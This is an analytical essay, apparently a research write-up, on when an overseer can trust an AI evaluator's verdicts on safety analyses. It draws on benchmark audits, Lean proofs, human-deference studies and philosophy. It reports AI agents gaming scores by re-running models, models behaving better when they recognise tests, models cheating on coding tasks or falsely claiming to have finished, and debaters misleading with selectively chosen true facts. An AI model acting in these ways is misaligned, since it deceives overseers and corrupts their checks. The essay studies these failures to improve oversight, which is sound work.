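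Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), found AI agents trying something similar. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, invented methods for training other models and received a score for each one. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of those cases, an agent had re-run the same model, hoping that random variation would raise its score. One agent described this in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". The damage was small, since only one of these re-runs reached the top three on its leaderboard, but the agents had worked out for themselves that repeating a run could raise a score.

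### When the answer key is wrong

Even professionally made answer keys can be badly wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems that developers used to compare coding models, with automated tests to check each solution. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is 82 problems, about one in six of the whole set. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so a good score might partly reflect memory.

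FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, which were written by mathematicians and have definite answers. The corrected version released in June 2026, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, came with an update that addressed errors in 42% of all the benchmark's problems. Whether a safety analysis has a serious flaw is much less definite, so judgments about that should be harder to get right.

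Mistakes in the answer key can make a worse evaluator score higher than a better one. If specialists misjudged 10 of the 200 analyses, an evaluator that was right about all 200 would score 95%. An evaluator that made the same 10 mistakes as the specialists, and no others, would score 100%, and the overseer would prefer it.

Mistakes in the answer key also weaken the 3/n rule. A wrong pass either disagrees with the key or repeats a mistake in it, so the true error rate can be as high as the rate of disagreement plus the rate of mistakes in the key. If the key is wrong about 5% of the passes, the upper limit after 200 clean checks is 6.5% instead of 1.5%, and more checks against the same key can't bring it below 5%.

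Specialists could recheck the cases where the evaluator disagreed with them. OpenAI did roughly this when it audited the problems that models failed, which is a sensible way to find tests that are too strict. But it won't find tests that are too lenient, because models pass those. Rechecking only disagreements would likewise miss errors that the specialists and the evaluator share, so the specialists should also recheck some analyses on which they agreed.

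### When the evaluator recognises a test

An evaluator might also behave differently when it recognises a test. The best-known evidence that models can do this is in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from the user, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness itself made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to ordinary use.

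Those experiments show that a test can change what it is meant to measure, though they measured honesty and don't show that an evaluator would miss more flaws outside a test. Small clues might be enough to cause such a change. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, imagine an AI researcher that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. They add that models can sometimes tell who wrote a text from subtle signs a human reviewer wouldn't think to check.

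More recently, researchers have checked whether training has the side effect of making a model better at recognising tests. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data to improve the behaviour of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. They rejected any solution that made the model more aware of being evaluated, because it might then have behaved better only when it thought it was being tested.

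An overseer can avoid most of this problem if specialists can check the work. She lets the evaluator review its ordinary workload, then gives the specialists a random sample of its verdicts to check. Nothing in a sampled analysis could have marked it as a test, because she chose it only after the evaluator had given its verdict. This doesn't help with analyses that even the specialists can't settle.

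### Relying on AI for alignment research

AI developers face that harder situation in *alignment research*, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. They would like AIs to do more of this research, perhaps including assessing whether the next model is safe. Nobody can safely check such an assessment by releasing the model, because a mistake might be catastrophic.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, examined the grounds for trusting such work in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). Someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can read the book, which Carlsmith calls *output-focused* evaluation, or look into who wrote it and how, which he calls *process-focused*. The overseer evaluates the output when she reads the safety analysis, and the process when she consults the evaluator's track record.

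The less people can judge the quality of work from the output, the more they depend on evidence about how it was produced. They often have good evidence that a human colleague is trying to do the research well. They have less evidence of this for an AI, so they need to know how its behaviour generalises from work they can check to work they can't.

Carlsmith thinks this gap is much wider in some fields than in others. Some work only has to improve a number, such as a model's accuracy at predicting text. Ordinary science takes more judgment, but experiments and mathematics resolve many disagreements, and people have a good record of evaluating it. In *conceptual research*, such as philosophy or forecasts of the distant future, people can only think and argue, and they often go on disagreeing. He expects much alignment research to resemble ordinary science and is fairly optimistic that AIs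 could do it in a way people can evaluate. He also hopes this research could help test and improve methods for evaluating the conceptual part of alignment. But he accepts that judging the whole case that a model is safe is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many different results into one estimate of the risk.

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, thinks developers may hand work over to AIs if the AIs are at least as capable and trustworthy as the human experts they would replace. By trustworthy he means that the AIs' behaviour in tests is representative of their behaviour in use, in every way that matters for safety. He argues that this will probably be true if the tests resemble the real task and the AIs aren't pretending to be safe.

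The argument depends heavily on the tests resembling the task. A translator whose honesty and care are genuine could still design a dangerous bridge. Clymer therefore asks for separate evidence of skill. Because testing years of research in advance is impractical, he suggests extending the AIs' tasks gradually, with AIs that people already trust helping to test the next stage. Going from one-month projects to ten-year projects would take about seven doublings. If each doubling carried a 2% chance of a serious error that nobody corrected, the chance of at least one would be about 13%. Clymer hopes the AIs would notice and correct such errors along the way, but says he doesn't know if they would.

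In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt asks for more direct evidence. He mostly sets aside the danger that an AI is deceiving its testers, but still thinks it has to be competent, well calibrated and really trying to do a good job on questions where nobody can tell whether it has. He wants tests of such work and describes several ways to approximate them. Testers could remove known results in string theory from an AI's training data and see whether it rediscovers them. They could also compare its answers with good unpublished research.

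His most useful suggestion for the overseer is to measure how performance changes as checking gets harder. The evaluator missed 12 (30%) of the 40 flawed analyses her specialists found. She could group the 40 by how long the specialists needed to find the flaw. The table shows two ways the 12 misses could be distributed across these groups.

| Time specialists needed | Flawed analyses | Missed, if difficulty matters | Missed, if it doesn't |
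|---|---|---|---|
| A day | 20 | 4 (20%) | 6 (30%) |
| A week | 10 | 3 (30%) | 3 (30%) |
| A month | 10 | 5 (50%) | 3 (30%) |

If the evaluator missed the same share of flaws in every group, she would have some reason to expect it to miss about 30% of those that would take the specialists longer than a month to find. If the share rose from 20% to 50% across the groups, she should expect it to miss more than 50% of them, even though the overall figure was 30%. With only ten analyses in a group, she could easily mistake one pattern for the other.

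Greenblatt expects such tests to provide a useful signal but not a high level of assurance. Projects that involve a lot of conceptual reasoning may take people years to check, even with help. He still thinks deferring to AIs could be the best option for people with very little time, although he says the risks would be huge. Lack of time would then give people a reason to act on an AI's conclusions without giving them any more reason to believe them.

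Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, are more pessimistic. They argue that AIs could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if none of them meant to deceive. They are concerned about tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as inferring from an honesty test how a model will behave in use. An AI trained on people's judgments of such work will learn their mistakes. Training also rewards whatever people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones they don't notice.

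Bowkis and colleagues give further reasons to expect AI errors to be harder to find than human ones. AIs may make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, use arguments that people can't follow, or produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry. Bowkis and colleagues also cite developers' tests on coding tasks as evidence that current models already make serious errors. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of attempts at impossible tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. But the developers caught these errors, so the figures don't measure how many errors people miss.

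Their other argument applies even if every individual study is correct. Suppose ten studies each find no sign that a model is dangerous, and each had a 20% chance of missing the danger if it existed. If the studies were independent, the chance that all ten would miss it is about one in ten million. But they might all assume the same theory of how models behave. If that theory has a 5% chance of being wrong, and all ten studies would miss the danger if it were wrong, the chance that they all miss it is at least 5%. An evaluator could correctly pass each individual study and still leave the overseer far too confident that the model is safe.

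Carlsmith disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues mainly about how much people can learn by studying generalisation. Carlsmith thinks that testing AIs on questions with known answers could reveal a good deal about how they behave when the answers are unknown. Bowkis and colleagues reply that nobody can directly measure generalisation to a task they can't evaluate. They are right, but the same difficulty applies to any inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. A steady trend across increasingly hard problems is still evidence, though it gets weaker the further the overseer extrapolates, and it can't rule out a sudden change.

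The August 2026 experiment by Chen and colleagues is evidence about the part of alignment research where success is measurable. They chose ten ways models misbehave, including deception, flattery and giving in to harmful requests, because public benchmarks existed for all of them. For each one, five AI agents had up to 48 hours to find training methods that improved a small open model's scores on three to five benchmarks. For all ten, the model trained with the top method outscored the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers chose for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

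Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, covering seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison is unfair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts.

The results on the unseen benchmark give a reason to trust the methods without relying on anyone's opinion of them. They also show that broad testing mattered, because methods that agents developed against a single benchmark didn't generalise. But generalising from some deception benchmarks to another is a much smaller step than generalising to a question with no benchmark, and Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to open-ended research. In a further test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 both invented conversations to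 provoke bad behaviour and scored the replies, so anyone who relies on that test is partly relying on another AI evaluator's verdict.

The experiment also shows what small samples can rule out. The researchers disqualified any method that significantly harmed a model's general abilities, which they measured with 200 to 300 questions per benchmark. The winning methods all passed, yet scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and in five of them by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. With so few questions, the check could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues write that the check "rules out a collapse" but doesn't certify that nothing has changed.

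### Machine-checked proof

In mathematics, people can sometimes check an AI's argument without judging it themselves or knowing anything about the AI's record. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs. An author writes the theorem as a formal statement and then gives a proof in steps so explicit that a computer can confirm that each one follows. If Lean accepts an AI's proof, the proof is as good as anyone's, even if the AI fails nine times out of ten.

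A plausible proof is weak evidence if nobody can check it. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presented an AI's attempts at ten research-level problems, that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Some purported solutions to these problems looked credible at first, but experts were questioning them almost as soon as the answers came out, according to Scientific American.

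With a Lean proof, the reader instead has to trust the checker and the formal statement. The checker, the part of Lean that accepts or rejects proofs, is less of a worry because it is a fairly small program with many users, and programmers have written independent versions to compare it with.

The formal statement needs more attention, because Lean can't check whether it matches the conjecture it is named after. A human reader has to do that. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and nobody had proved it despite more than 250 years of trying. If someone accidentally defined "prime" to include every odd number, Lean would accept a very short proof, since any even number is 1 plus an odd number. That proof would be valid, but it wouldn't settle Goldbach's conjecture. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* makes the same distinction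 about ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026, each with a Lean proof.

Reading the statement is usually much less work than reading the proof. But in advanced mathematics the statement may depend on many specialised definitions, and a layperson would have to ask an expert whether they are right. If an AI wrote both the statement and the proof, its reliability matters again. Scientific American wrote that Lean certification "all but guarantees" the correctness of OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. That claim was fair only assuming someone had checked the statement.

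OpenAI's next release contained both kinds of result. On 6 October 2026, it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that it had given about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors.

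Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Reports differ on who found the error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that its own audit found it, whereas Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts.

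The error rate may be higher than the 0.4% suggested by three withdrawals out of 722, because withdrawals reflect only the errors that people had found by then, and few had looked closely. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard went through 30 manuscripts close to his own field, thought seven were relevant and found only one with a formal verification. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but thought that some proofs would have errors, possibly serious ones. He worried mainly about the results without Lean proofs.

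The successful Lean proofs are some evidence that the model is good at mathematics, but treating them as a clean track record and applying the 3/n rule to the other results would be a mistake. A false result can't get a Lean proof if its formal statement is right, so any false results are among those without one. If 10% of the main results were false, about 17% of the unformalised ones would be. To accept an unformalised result, a reader who can't follow the argument has to trust the model that wrote it and whoever at OpenAI reviewed it.

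Lean could help with only a small part of the overseer's safety analysis. A proof might establish that the monitoring software records every command sent through a certain channel, if the formal description of the software is accurate. Someone would have to inspect the company's actual systems to determine whether the new model could find another channel.

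## Whether people respond to an AI's reasons or to its say-so

A computer can check a Lean proof, but a reader has to weigh most of the reasons an AI evaluator gives. An overseer who accepts a verdict may have weighed the reasons for it or only found them impressive. An observer couldn't tell which, and the overseer might not know herself.

To separate the effect of an AI's reasons from the effect of its say-so, researchers can keep the reasons fixed and change who people think gave them, or keep the source fixed and change the reasons.

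| What changes | People who weigh reasons | People who go by say-so |
|---|---|---|
| The source, with the same reasons | No effect | A more trusted source persuades them more |
| The reasons, from the same source | Better reasons persuade them more | No effect |

Most people presumably do some of both, so the size of each effect matters more than whether it exists.

### The uncle's laptop

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) made both kinds of change using everyday moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, someone has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds it would sell for $300 online. UK participants marked what the person should do on a slider from −50 (the self-interested option) to 50 (the altruistic one).

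In the first study, 189 people read six dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice written by GPT-4o. The researchers attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy". People who read self-interested advice gave more self-interested answers than those who read altruistic advice, by about 13 points under one name and 15 under the other. The difference between those two effects was well within chance, although participants rated Shields as more reliable than ChatGPT (58 out of 100, against 51).

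In the second study, 490 people first got to know an AI called AdviceAI, which was GPT-4o with hidden instructions to be either useful or useless. One useless reply, to a question about teammates who weren't doing their share, recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. People rated the quality of the useful version at 38 and the useless one at −33, on a scale from −50 to 50. They then returned to a dilemma they had already answered, this time with advice from the first study. Self-interested and altruistic advice moved people's answers about 24 points apart after the useful version and about 29 points apart after the useless one, a difference that could also have been due to chance.

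So a bad history didn't make the advice detectably less persuasive. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that overseers will pay attention to track records, but the history was only three exchanges long, and a log of 200 scored verdicts would be harder to ignore. The one sensible piece of advice at the end also raised the useless version's quality rating from −33 to about 1, so many participants may have decided that this advice was right.

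The third study, with 663 people, kept the source fixed. AdviceAI was always useful and always recommended the self-interested option, but its reasons varied.

- *Good reasons* included the point that the extra $100 could pay for future upgrades.
- With *no reasons*, the recommendation came with a neutral restatement of the dilemma, to make it about as long as the others.
- *Absurd reasons* included the claim that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

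When given no reasons, people moved about 7 points towards the recommendation. Good reasons were not detectably more persuasive than none. After absurd reasons, people moved about 7 points away from it. The kind of reasons accounted for about 10% of the variation in how people's answers changed, and a large part of that came from the contrast between absurd reasons and none. Landes and colleagues had not predicted the movement away, so they treat it cautiously. They add that Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl independently found that a short justification did not make ChatGPT's advice on a life-or-death dilemma more persuasive.

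They conclude that people defer to advice if it seems good enough, without looking much further. Participants who saw good reasons were more likely to say the reasons had made them rethink, even though their answers hadn't moved detectably more than other participants' answers. An overseer's impression that she has weighed the evaluator's reasons is therefore weak evidence that she has.

### Other ways to read the result

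The third study is too imprecise to rule out an effect of good reasons. Its published averages imply that people moved about 10 points with good reasons and 7 with none. A rough calculation from the test statistics puts the true difference anywhere from 1 point less movement with good reasons to 7 points more. So good reasons might add nothing to the effect of the recommendation, or might double it.

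Participants may also have already known most of the reasons, such as that $300 is more than $200. A bare recommendation could have prompted them to reconsider those reasons, in which case they were weighing reasons after all. However, people who saw the good reasons were more likely than the others to say the advice had raised something new, which counts against this explanation. An overseer reading about a two-hundred-page analysis depends much more on the evaluator to supply the reasons, so stating them could matter more.

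The results don't fit simple deference well either. Someone who goes by say-so should care who is speaking, yet neither the philosopher's name nor AdviceAI's history made a detectable difference. Landes and colleagues explain this by saying that people judge each piece of advice separately. Alternatively, almost any suggestion might move people a little, whoever makes it. Researchers could test this by telling some participants that a coin toss had picked the recommendation. If those participants moved as far as the others, it would be an overstatement to call the effect deference.

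The reaction to absurd reasons shows that people read them closely enough to notice nonsense. This offers limited protection, because a bad review of a safety analysis is less likely to contain obvious nonsense than a plausible argument with one assumption missing. The studies did not test arguments of that kind.

### One adviser or two

Moral dilemmas like the uncle's laptop have no agreed answer, so these studies can't show whether the advice improved anyone's judgment. With questions that have known answers, researchers can also test whether people follow an AI more readily when it is right. Someone who went by its say-so alone would follow it just as readily when it was wrong.

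In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics. Each person judged some claims after a *debate*, in which two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers, and others after hearing a single GPT-4o adviser argue for an answer picked at random. All the AIs could cite sources, and the judges could question them over three rounds. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

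| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, mainstream judges | 64% | 71% |
| Debate, sceptical judges | 62% | 69% |
| Single adviser, mainstream judges | 63% | 56% |
| Single adviser, sceptical judges | 59% | 64% |

Overall, judges were right 70% of the time after a debate and 60% after a single adviser. Debate's advantage was about 15 points among mainstream judges, but among sceptics it was under 5 points and could have been due to chance.

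In the sessions with a single adviser, judges heard reasons for only one side. When the adviser disagreed with a judge and was right, the judge switched to the correct answer 75% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, its well-sourced argument led the judge to give up a correct answer 51% of the time. So people did respond to more than say-so, although the arguments for true claims may have been better, or judges who began with the right answer may have had better grounds for keeping it.

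Debate did better partly because judges kept more of the correct answers they started with. Mainstream judges abandoned a correct answer in 9% of debates and 23% of sessions with a single adviser. Judges' confidence also matched their accuracy better after debates.

But the single adviser was right only about half the time, so its say-so was no guide to the right answer. Most people wouldn't use an evaluator like that. The published figures imply that judges were right 84% of the time when the adviser was right and 37% of the time when it was wrong. If people reacted the same way to an adviser that was right 75% of the time, they would be right about 72% of the time, slightly more often than after a debate. If the adviser was right 90% of the time, they would be right about 79% of the time.

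### When the AI is usually right

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this more realistic case. They told participants that an AI was correct most of the time but not always, and chose questions so that it was right on three out of four. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban (an artificial language), and few participants knew much about any of these subjects.

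In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, chatted with GPT-3.5 about them and answered again. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but anyone who had copied the model's original answers would have scored 75%.

People moved further towards the model's answer when it was right. Someone who began at 50% would typically have ended up about 82% confident in a right answer from the model and 69% confident in a wrong one. Reading both arguments made people more cautious, so the same person would have ended up about 74% confident in the model's answer instead of 83%. It didn't significantly improve accuracy overall (73% against 69%). In an exploratory analysis, it did help on the questions the model had got wrong, which matter most to an overseer. But the probabilities people gave were less accurate overall, because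 people trusted the model less even though it was usually right.

Recchia and colleagues also read the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model gave the right answer this time. In 40 others, people caught it contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from what it told them, or both. Cross-examination can therefore expose mistakes, but it would be less useful against an evaluator that was wrong but never contradicted itself.

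The second study gave people much more time. Each of 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions over several weeks. They read GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes per question checking it online. Half also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4. The group with the list was right 73% of the time and the group without it 74%. A separate group of ten, who searched the web without AI help, also got 73%, though two of them scored close to 90%, higher than anyone in the main study.

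Online research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when that answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people took support for any one of its claims as support for its conclusion. Similarly, an overseer who reads "no serious flaw" before she opens the analysis might confirm that the monitoring logs exist, the dates match and the tests took place, and become more confident in the verdict without looking for what the document leaves out. It would help to know whether people do better if they research a question before seeing the AI's answer. The results from the group of ten are suggestive, but the group is too small to settle this.

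These studies used models from 2023, and current ones may give better reasons and better research advice. They are probably also right more often, which makes it harder for people to improve on their answers. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people aided by an AI had outperformed both the AI and unaided people. They concluded that part of the advantage probably came from people answering for themselves when they knew the answer and deferring to the AI when they didn't. That strategy works only while people know things the AI doesn't.

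### Human judges and AI judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) compared people with AI models as judges of the same debates. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the 507 human judges began with a false belief about the general topic.

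Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among people who heard a single adviser. The debate group started ten points lower, which makes its gain look more impressive than it is. Even if the debates had only confused everyone into guessing, the group's accuracy would have risen to 50%. Judging from the percentages, the group had about 92 people, too few for 57.6% to be clearly better than guessing. Pooling these people with others who read debates in an experiment on group discussion gives stronger evidence. The combined group was right 61.3% of the time, which is hard to attribute to chance.

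Judges' confidence after a debate helped predict whether they were right. About 28% of the judgments in this pool were rated at least 85 out of 100 for confidence, and 75% of those were right. In a reanalysis that combined individual judgments into votes weighted by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after them. Having people discuss the debates with each other added nothing. If the overseer wants help from colleagues, she should probably have each of them read both sides alone and vote before they talk.

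The results for AI judges were mixed. The judges were deliberately weaker than the debaters, and most already knew many of the answers. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could have been chance. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues suggest that a debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacks. A judge that already knows the answer has little to gain from a debate and can still be persuaded to choose a wrong answer.

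AI judges may also defer to others' opinions rather than their reasons. In one test, researchers gave three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 conflicting beliefs, then had them discuss a debate and answer again. Copies in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority. When they had to reach agreement, the figures were 54% and 5%. Minority judges who were right switched somewhat more often than those who were wrong. This looks like conformity, although a majority of two also offers more arguments than a minority of one. In panels of seven judges drawn from different models, those who were wrong switched more often. An overseer who lets several copies of one evaluator confer before reporting may therefore lose a correct dissent.

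### Misleading with true statements

Someone can weigh true reasons carefully and still come away with a false impression. Suppose the company's monitoring caught 57 of 60 test attacks, and all three missed attacks went through the same backup server. An evaluator could open its report with the 95% catch rate or with what the three misses had in common. Both openings would be accurate, but only the second would make most readers ask about the server.

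In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue mathematically that a debater can usually win with many different sets of accurate arguments, so it can choose the facts, framing and order that also serve some other aim. In their model, one debater reports a series of estimates, a second can challenge them, and the judge tolerates small errors. The first debater can therefore shift every estimate slightly in the same direction without losing. Each estimate conveys very little about the hidden matter, but the total conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose checking for errors that are consistently in the same direction, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

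The argument applies even when the evaluator's analysis is sound and the overseer is right to accept its verdict. If the evaluator's choice of facts also convinced her that the company didn't need a second monitor, she would have formed an opinion that nobody had examined. The paper involved no human judges. It measures how much information a transcript contains about a side issue, and doesn't show that a reader would be misled. The overseer could still ask a second evaluator to list the true facts that count most against the first one's account.

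### Whether the displayed reasons are the real ones

Even when an evaluator gives good reasons, they may not be the ones that led to its verdict. Many models generate a *chain of thought*, text in which they appear to work through a problem before answering. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (November 2026) that people shouldn't treat this text as an explanation of the answer. Generating it can make answers more accurate, but earlier studies found that it doesn't always reflect how the model reached them. Users often don't see the full text, and may instead get a summary by a smaller model or just a label such as "evaluating".

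Lack and colleagues also worry that text like "I initially assumed X, but on reflection…" makes the model look like a thinker, and therefore like something a person could defer to. They argue for this but don't test it experimentally, and they acknowledge that displaying a chain of thought doesn't necessarily increase deference, since people also have to believe that the system knows more than they do. They still recommend actively discouraging people from asking models to give reasons for their outputs.

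That recommendation seems too strong, because it matters whether the overseer can check the reasons. If the evaluator cites a test on page 120, the overseer can look it up. If the test is there, it supports the analysis whether or not it influenced the evaluator. Landes and colleagues make a similar point about moral advice, where a good reason is still good even if it comes from something with no concern for truth.

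But suppose the evaluator writes, "I compared the test logs with the reported results and they matched." The overseer can't check this just by thinking about it. The statement helps her only if the evaluator made the comparison, so a gap between the reasons it gives and the process it followed would be serious here.

She can test some of the reasons the evaluator gives, much as researchers can test an explanation of a skin diagnosis by changing the mole's colour. In the reasons variant, she could give the evaluator a copy of the analysis with the evidence for both assumptions removed. If the evaluator still reported no serious flaw, she would have good reason to doubt that its verdict depended on that evidence.

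### What to show the overseer

The presentation with the best experimental support is a debate, in which the judge hears a case for each answer and each side can rebut the other. Debates helped people more than a single adviser that was right about half the time. That comparison is of limited use to an overseer whose evaluator is right in 93% of its passes. People who judged debates about COVID-19 were right 70% of the time. Her questions differ from theirs, so the 70% and 93% aren't directly comparable, but they give her no reason to think that reading a debate would let her safely overrule such an evaluator. She could use debates to decide which passes to send to specialists, for example those where she has read both sides and is confident that the evaluator missed something.

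None of these experiments gave people a detailed track record together with the reasons. They also used short arguments about questions with two possible answers, and such arguments are much easier to take in than a two-hundred-page document. A closer test would use safety analyses that specialists had already examined. Participants would see the evaluator's true record and its verdict, along with sound reasons, reasons with one hidden gap, or no reasons. If they were weighing the reasons, those given reasons with a gap should accept the verdict less often than those given sound ones.

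The researchers could then take the evaluator away and give everyone a second analysis with one assumption changed. This would show whether the reasons had taught people anything they could use in a similar case. Carro and colleagues came closest to testing this when they asked some people about a related question instead of the one debated. Accuracy on the related question after the debate was 58%, compared with 51% on the original question before it, and neither figure was reliably better than guessing.

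## Whether an accepted verdict is the person's own judgment

When an overseer signs off on the safety analysis, she may believe the verdict, endorse the evaluator, or have judged the analysis herself. Believing the verdict only means thinking that the analysis is sound. Endorsing the evaluator means concluding that its verdicts on such analyses are worth accepting. To judge the analysis herself, she has to reach a view by considering its tests, assumptions and reasoning.

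She can do any of these without the others. A tired overseer may believe a bare verdict out of habit, without asking whether the evaluator is any good. She may endorse the evaluator but disbelieve this verdict because a colleague has found a flaw. She may also judge the analysis unsound but believe it is sound because she remembers that the evaluator does better than she does. Fricker (2014), in *Epistemic Trust in Oneself and Others*, calls this *strong deference*, giving up a firm opinion for someone else's. In *weak deference*, a person accepts what another says on a topic where she had no strong opinion. After strong deference, the overseer believes the opposite of what she judged, so her belief can hardly be her own judgment of the analysis.

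### Three accounts of ownership

Immanuel Kant gave a strict account of thinking for oneself in his 1784 essay *What Is Enlightenment?* He described immaturity as the inability to use one's own understanding without another person's guidance, and told his readers to have the courage to use theirs. His examples include relying on a book for one's understanding and on a doctor to choose one's diet.

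Kant only partly agreed with Locke. In an essay of 1786, he allowed that someone who has never been to Rome can know from other people's reports that the city exists. He also blamed people for their immaturity only if it came from a lack of courage, not a lack of understanding. An overseer with a week to assess two hundred pages may therefore be blameless for relying on the evaluator. But on Kant's account, she still hasn't used her own understanding to judge whether the analysis is sound.

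On the *self-government* account, which draws on Zagzebski and Fricker, a person can govern her own beliefs by choosing her sources well and watching for signs that they have gone wrong. Zagzebski argues from self-trust. Nobody can show that their memory, perception and reasoning are reliable without using them, so everyone has to trust them to some extent. She thinks consistency then requires people to give the same initial trust to nearly all other human beings, because they share these faculties.

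Fricker agrees that self-trust is inescapable but denies that it commits people to trusting everyone. In her view, people use their own faculties to build a picture of the world, and learn from it who is reliable about what. They seldom need to compare anyone's reliability with their own. She argues that people should defer weakly to a speaker when they have empirical grounds to think the speaker is an expert on the topic, and strongly when they have such grounds to think the speaker is more expert than they are.

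Zagzebski's argument gives the overseer little help with an AI evaluator, because the evaluator doesn't share the overseer's faculties in any obvious sense. Fricker's rule is easier to extend to AI, because a track record is empirical evidence of expertise.

The point about self-trust also challenges Kant. If a person has to rely on her own reasoning without independent proof that it works, why should relying on it make a judgment hers when relying on a well-tested evaluator does not? A follower of Kant can answer that she uses her own reasoning to assess the monitoring and the tests, whereas the evaluator's record is evidence only about the evaluator.

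On the *answerability* account, a judgment is a person's own if she can defend it and would revise it for relevant reasons, however she came by it. She may have first heard it from the evaluator, as a student first hears a proof from a teacher, and made it her own later.

The three accounts give different results for the judgment that the analysis is sound.

| Account | Bare verdict | Track record | Reasons |
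|---|---|---|---|
| Kant's | Not hers | Not hers | Hers if she has thought the reasons through |
| Self-government | Not hers, because she had no grounds for choosing this source | Hers | Hers |
| Answerability | Not hers | Not hers, though her trust in the evaluator is | Hers as far as she can answer objections |

They disagree most clearly about the track-record variant. A defender of the self-government account can point out that the overseer has examined the record, asked whether the earlier analyses resembled this one and looked for defeaters. That takes judgment, perhaps more than reading the document would, but it is judgment about the evaluator. She will know that she has to reconsider if a colleague tells her that the evaluator missed three obvious flaws last week, but she won't know whether to change her mind if he tells her that both of the analysis's assumptions depend on a single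 logging server.

Kant's account and the answerability account can also disagree in the reasons variant. Suppose the overseer works through the reasons carefully, signs, and then refuses to listen to anyone who mentions the server. She used her own understanding to reach her conclusion. But if no relevant fact could change her mind, it is hard to still call the conclusion a judgment.

The self-government account describes responsible trust well, but it doesn't answer the question about the analysis. The answerability account seems the best of the three for that question. On this account, ownership can come in degrees, and anyone can test it by asking the overseer about the server.

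### A diagnosis at second hand

In Lackey's *Assertion and Isolated Second-Hand Knowledge*, an oncologist named Matilda gives her patient, Derek, a diagnosis she can't explain. Her only source is Nancy, a competent medical student who reviewed the test results on Matilda's day off. Lackey uses the case to argue against the common view that anyone who knows something is in a good enough position to assert it.

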